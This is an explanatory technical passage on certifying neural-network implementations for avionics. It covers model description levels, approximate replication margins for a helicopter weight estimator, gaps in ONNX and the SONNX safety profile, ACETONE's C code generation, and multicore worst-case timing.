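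### A frozen description of the model

The two Vs meet at the Machine Learning Model Description, a fixed record of the trained network. It contains the operations, the connections between them and the final weights, but nothing needed only for training, such as the learning rate. The implementers work from this description, so it must have only one meaning.

Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail, each of which includes the ones before it:

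| Level | What the description specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical operations on real numbers | Number format |
| SL1 | Number format, and the result when a value is out of range | Order of operations |
| SL2 | Order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials | Use of registers and arithmetic units |
| SL3 | Registers, arithmetic units and rounding | Nothing that affects the output |

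The compiler matters at SL3 because it can change the last digits of a result. Many processors have an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding once instead of twice, so the result can depend on whether the compiler uses it. The result can also change if the compiler moves a value from a wide register to memory, which may round it.

### Exact and approximate replication

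In exact replication, the deployed network must produce the same bits as the trained model. Developers then have no deviation to justify, but they need to know what the training framework does at SL3, so they would have to reverse-engineer each new version of it. Earlier researchers who tried bit-accurate replication with ONNX, the exchange format, found that it took a lot of work. Valot and colleagues define exact replication over a set of sample inputs, so matching outputs alone would not prove that the two versions agree on every input. Proving that would require showing that both carry out the same operations in the same order.

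Approximate replication allows a small deviation. Let f be the correct answer, f₁ the trained model's output and f₂ the deployed network's output. For every input,

|f₂ − f| ≤ |f₁ − f| + |f₂ − f₁|.

Valot and colleagues apply this to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The trained model's average error was 0.053, and the designers allowed 0.07. If deployment never changes an output by more than 0.017, the deployed network's average error cannot exceed 0.07 on the same data. The developers repeat this calculation for every quality measure they used and keep the smallest margin, which was 0.008.

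Approximate replication therefore needs two pieces of evidence. The model's designers use data with known answers to show that the model meets each requirement with some margin. The implementers then show that the deployed network stays within that margin of the trained model, which they can do without the correct answers or even the list of quality measures.

The method also works for other tasks, such as object detection, where the network draws a box around each object. A common rule counts a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is more than 50% of the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the network predicts a box 72 pixels square in one corner. The overlap is 51.84%. If deployment shrinks the predicted box by two pixels in width and height, the overlap falls to 49% and the detection no longer counts. Valot and colleagues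 calculate the worst such change for every box in the test set, then look for the largest margin that keeps the overall score acceptable.

They tested the weight estimator on 4,288 samples and a second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, on 2,000. Generated C code ran on a PowerPC processor for embedded systems, and the reduced-precision versions ran on an Intel server:

| Version | Weight estimator: largest deviation | Within 0.008? | Load estimator: largest deviation | Within 0.015? |
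|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated C code, 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes | 0.002 | Yes |
| bf16 | 0.02 | No | 0.01 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes | 0.002 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No | 0.03 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No | 0.1 | No |

Valot and colleagues mark two deviations of 0.01 as failures although the limit is 0.015, presumably because they cut the figures to one digit.

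Their formula for squared errors has a more serious problem. It limits the increase in the mean squared error to ε² + 2ε|b|, where ε is the margin and b is the trained model's average error, counting errors as negative when the output is too low. That limit holds if deployment shifts every output by the same amount, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the model is 0.1 too high on one of two samples and 0.1 too low on the other, so b is zero. If deployment pushes each output 0.01 further from the correct answer, the mean squared error rises from 0.0100 to 0.0121, an increase of 0.0021, while the formula allows only 0.0001.

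A safe formula would replace |b| with the average size of the errors. The 0.008 margin for the weight estimator depends on squared errors and would fall to about 0.003 with this correction. The 32-bit code would still pass easily, but the 16-bit floating-point version would be borderline.

Even when the formulas are correct, the second piece of evidence comes from testing. Valot and colleagues measured the largest deviation on sample inputs and left proving the margin to future research. The error bounds that QEBVerif computes could provide such a proof, but only for small quantized networks.

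### A safety profile for ONNX

Valot and colleagues wrote their model descriptions in ONNX. Faults in ONNX conversion have already produced wrong networks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating properties of networks, notes that ONNX has no formal semantics. ONNX also changes often. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 versions of the ONNX operator set, with 149 additions and 217 updates.

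One gap in ONNX, according to Valot and colleagues, is that it does not define what happens when a result falls outside the range of the number format it records, such as 8-bit integers. If a network adds 1 to 127, the largest signed 8-bit integer, one team's implementation might wrap round to −128 and another's might stop at 127, even though both teams followed the same description.

The SONNX working group is writing a safety-related profile, a restricted version of ONNX with more precise definitions. For each operator, the group describes the behavior in words, defines it mathematically and gives examples. It also lists which inputs and settings ONNX allows and which of those the profile permits. The group then derives a formal specification from this document. A complete specification of the 8-bit addition would have to either define the result of an overflow or exclude the inputs that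 cause one.

Other gaps are easier to overlook. A user asked on ONNX's public issue list how Reshape should treat a tensor with no elements. Reshape can calculate one missing dimension from the total number of elements, but if another dimension is zero, any value for the missing one gives the correct total. Another user reported that, under one setting, ONNX's reference implementation of an operator that sums squares did not match the operator's specification. A developer who tested against that implementation could reproduce the mistake in their own code.

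The SONNX group aims to meet industrial and safety needs without diverging from ONNX, according to the programme for *Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, a workshop at the 2026 DATE conference. A precise profile would still need exporters and code generators that follow it. Valot and colleagues had to modify their exported ONNX models because the code generators supported only some operators. Developers need to review or test such a modified model unless they qualify the tools that make the changes.

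### From layers to loops with ACETONE

ACETONE, short for Avionics C Code Generator for Neural Networks, turns a trained network into ordinary C code. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022), in *ACETONE*, designed it so that engineers could trace the code to the model and calculate its worst-case running time. It handles feed-forward networks, in which data pass from input to output without looping back. They first defined each type of layer as a mathematical function. The program then works in three steps:

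1. It reads the network from an ONNX file or another supported format and records each layer and its connections.
2. It orders the layers so that each runs after the layers whose output it needs.
3. It fills in a C template for each layer and adds code that passes the results to the next one.

A layer with five inputs and 50 neurons, like the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, becomes two nested loops. In simplified form:

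```c
for (int i = 0; i < 50; ++i) {
    float sum = bias[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < 5; ++j)
        sum += weight[i][j] * input[j];
    output[i] = sum > 0 ? sum : 0;
}
```

The outer loop selects a neuron, and the inner loop adds its weighted inputs from first to last. The final line applies ReLU. Both loops have fixed limits, so the layer always performs 250 multiplications and its running time is predictable. A reviewer can compare the code with the layer's definition line by line. A convolution needs more loops because it also moves across the rows, columns and channels of an image.

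The C code specifies the order of operations, which corresponds to SL2. Developers check the code by running the same inputs through the training framework and the compiled program and comparing the outputs. De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues published a software package that lets others repeat their comparison. In Valot and colleagues' experiment, the outputs of the load estimator's ACETONE code differed from those of Keras by at most 0.0000007. Such a test should expose a missing layer or a transposed matrix, but it does not prove that the outputs agree on untested inputs.

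Valot and colleagues compiled the C code that ACETONE generates with DIAB, a commercial compiler without a correctness proof, with optimization switched off. No one seems to have published a case of compiling ACETONE's output with CompCert. This looks feasible, since the code is simple and CompCert supports PowerPC. CompCert would preserve the order of the floating-point operations, so a proof about the C code could extend to the compiled code. Functions such as exponentials would still depend on an unproved C library, and the proof would not cover ACETONE itself.

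### Small networks and long running times

*Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues, 2023) used ACAS Xu, LeNet, AlexNet and AudioNet as test networks. The slides do not give their sizes. A standard ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases, the usual version of LeNet-5 has about 60,000, and the usual version of AlexNet has about 60 million, but the team may have used smaller variants.

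ACETONE's first convolutions were slow, so De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues rewrote them as matrix multiplications, which cut the measured running time by 50% on average. They then divided the matrices into blocks that suit the processor's cache and vector registers, and report an average reduction of 98%. They did this in the generated code, without relying on compiler optimizations. Blocking can change the order of additions, so developers would need to compare the outputs again after choosing new block sizes.

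Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to processors with several cores. They tested a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with two of its branching modules where the original has nine. A timing analyser called OTAWA calculated an upper limit on the processor cycles for each layer:

| Part of the network | One core | Four cores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion cycles | 8% |
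| Section with parallel branches | 4.81 billion cycles | 2.60 billion cycles | 46% |

The overall gain was small because two early convolutions account for 83% of the single-core total, and each core ran both in full because the schedule did not divide them. At a billion cycles a second, even the four-core limit would be almost 27 seconds per input, far too slow for a live camera.

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated these limits for a different ARM chip because OTAWA did not support the processor in their experiment. The figures show the benefit of using more cores but do not bound the running time on the experiment's processor. On that processor, the whole network also ran 8% faster with four cores, but the section with parallel branches improved by only 31%. The cores can delay one another when they use shared memory. The researchers left a precise study of this interference for later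 and assumed a safety margin in every time limit.

Their design avoids one source of numerical variation. When a GPU kernel splits a sum, the order of additions can change. Their design assigns whole layers to cores and leaves each layer's code unchanged, so adding cores should not change that order within a layer.

A faster chip would help, but Aït-Aïssa and colleagues say the aviation industry is not yet ready to install dedicated accelerators. They recommend ordinary processors for small and medium-sized networks, and memory further limits how large those networks can be. More complex designs are also a problem. None of the code generators that Valot and colleagues considered supported their weight estimator's layers, which carry information from one time step to the next. They therefore rebuilt the network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated the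 C code from that version.

None of this work makes the trained function more accurate. The weight estimator's largest error against the correct answers was 0.55, almost 800,000 times the largest deviation that the generated code introduced.
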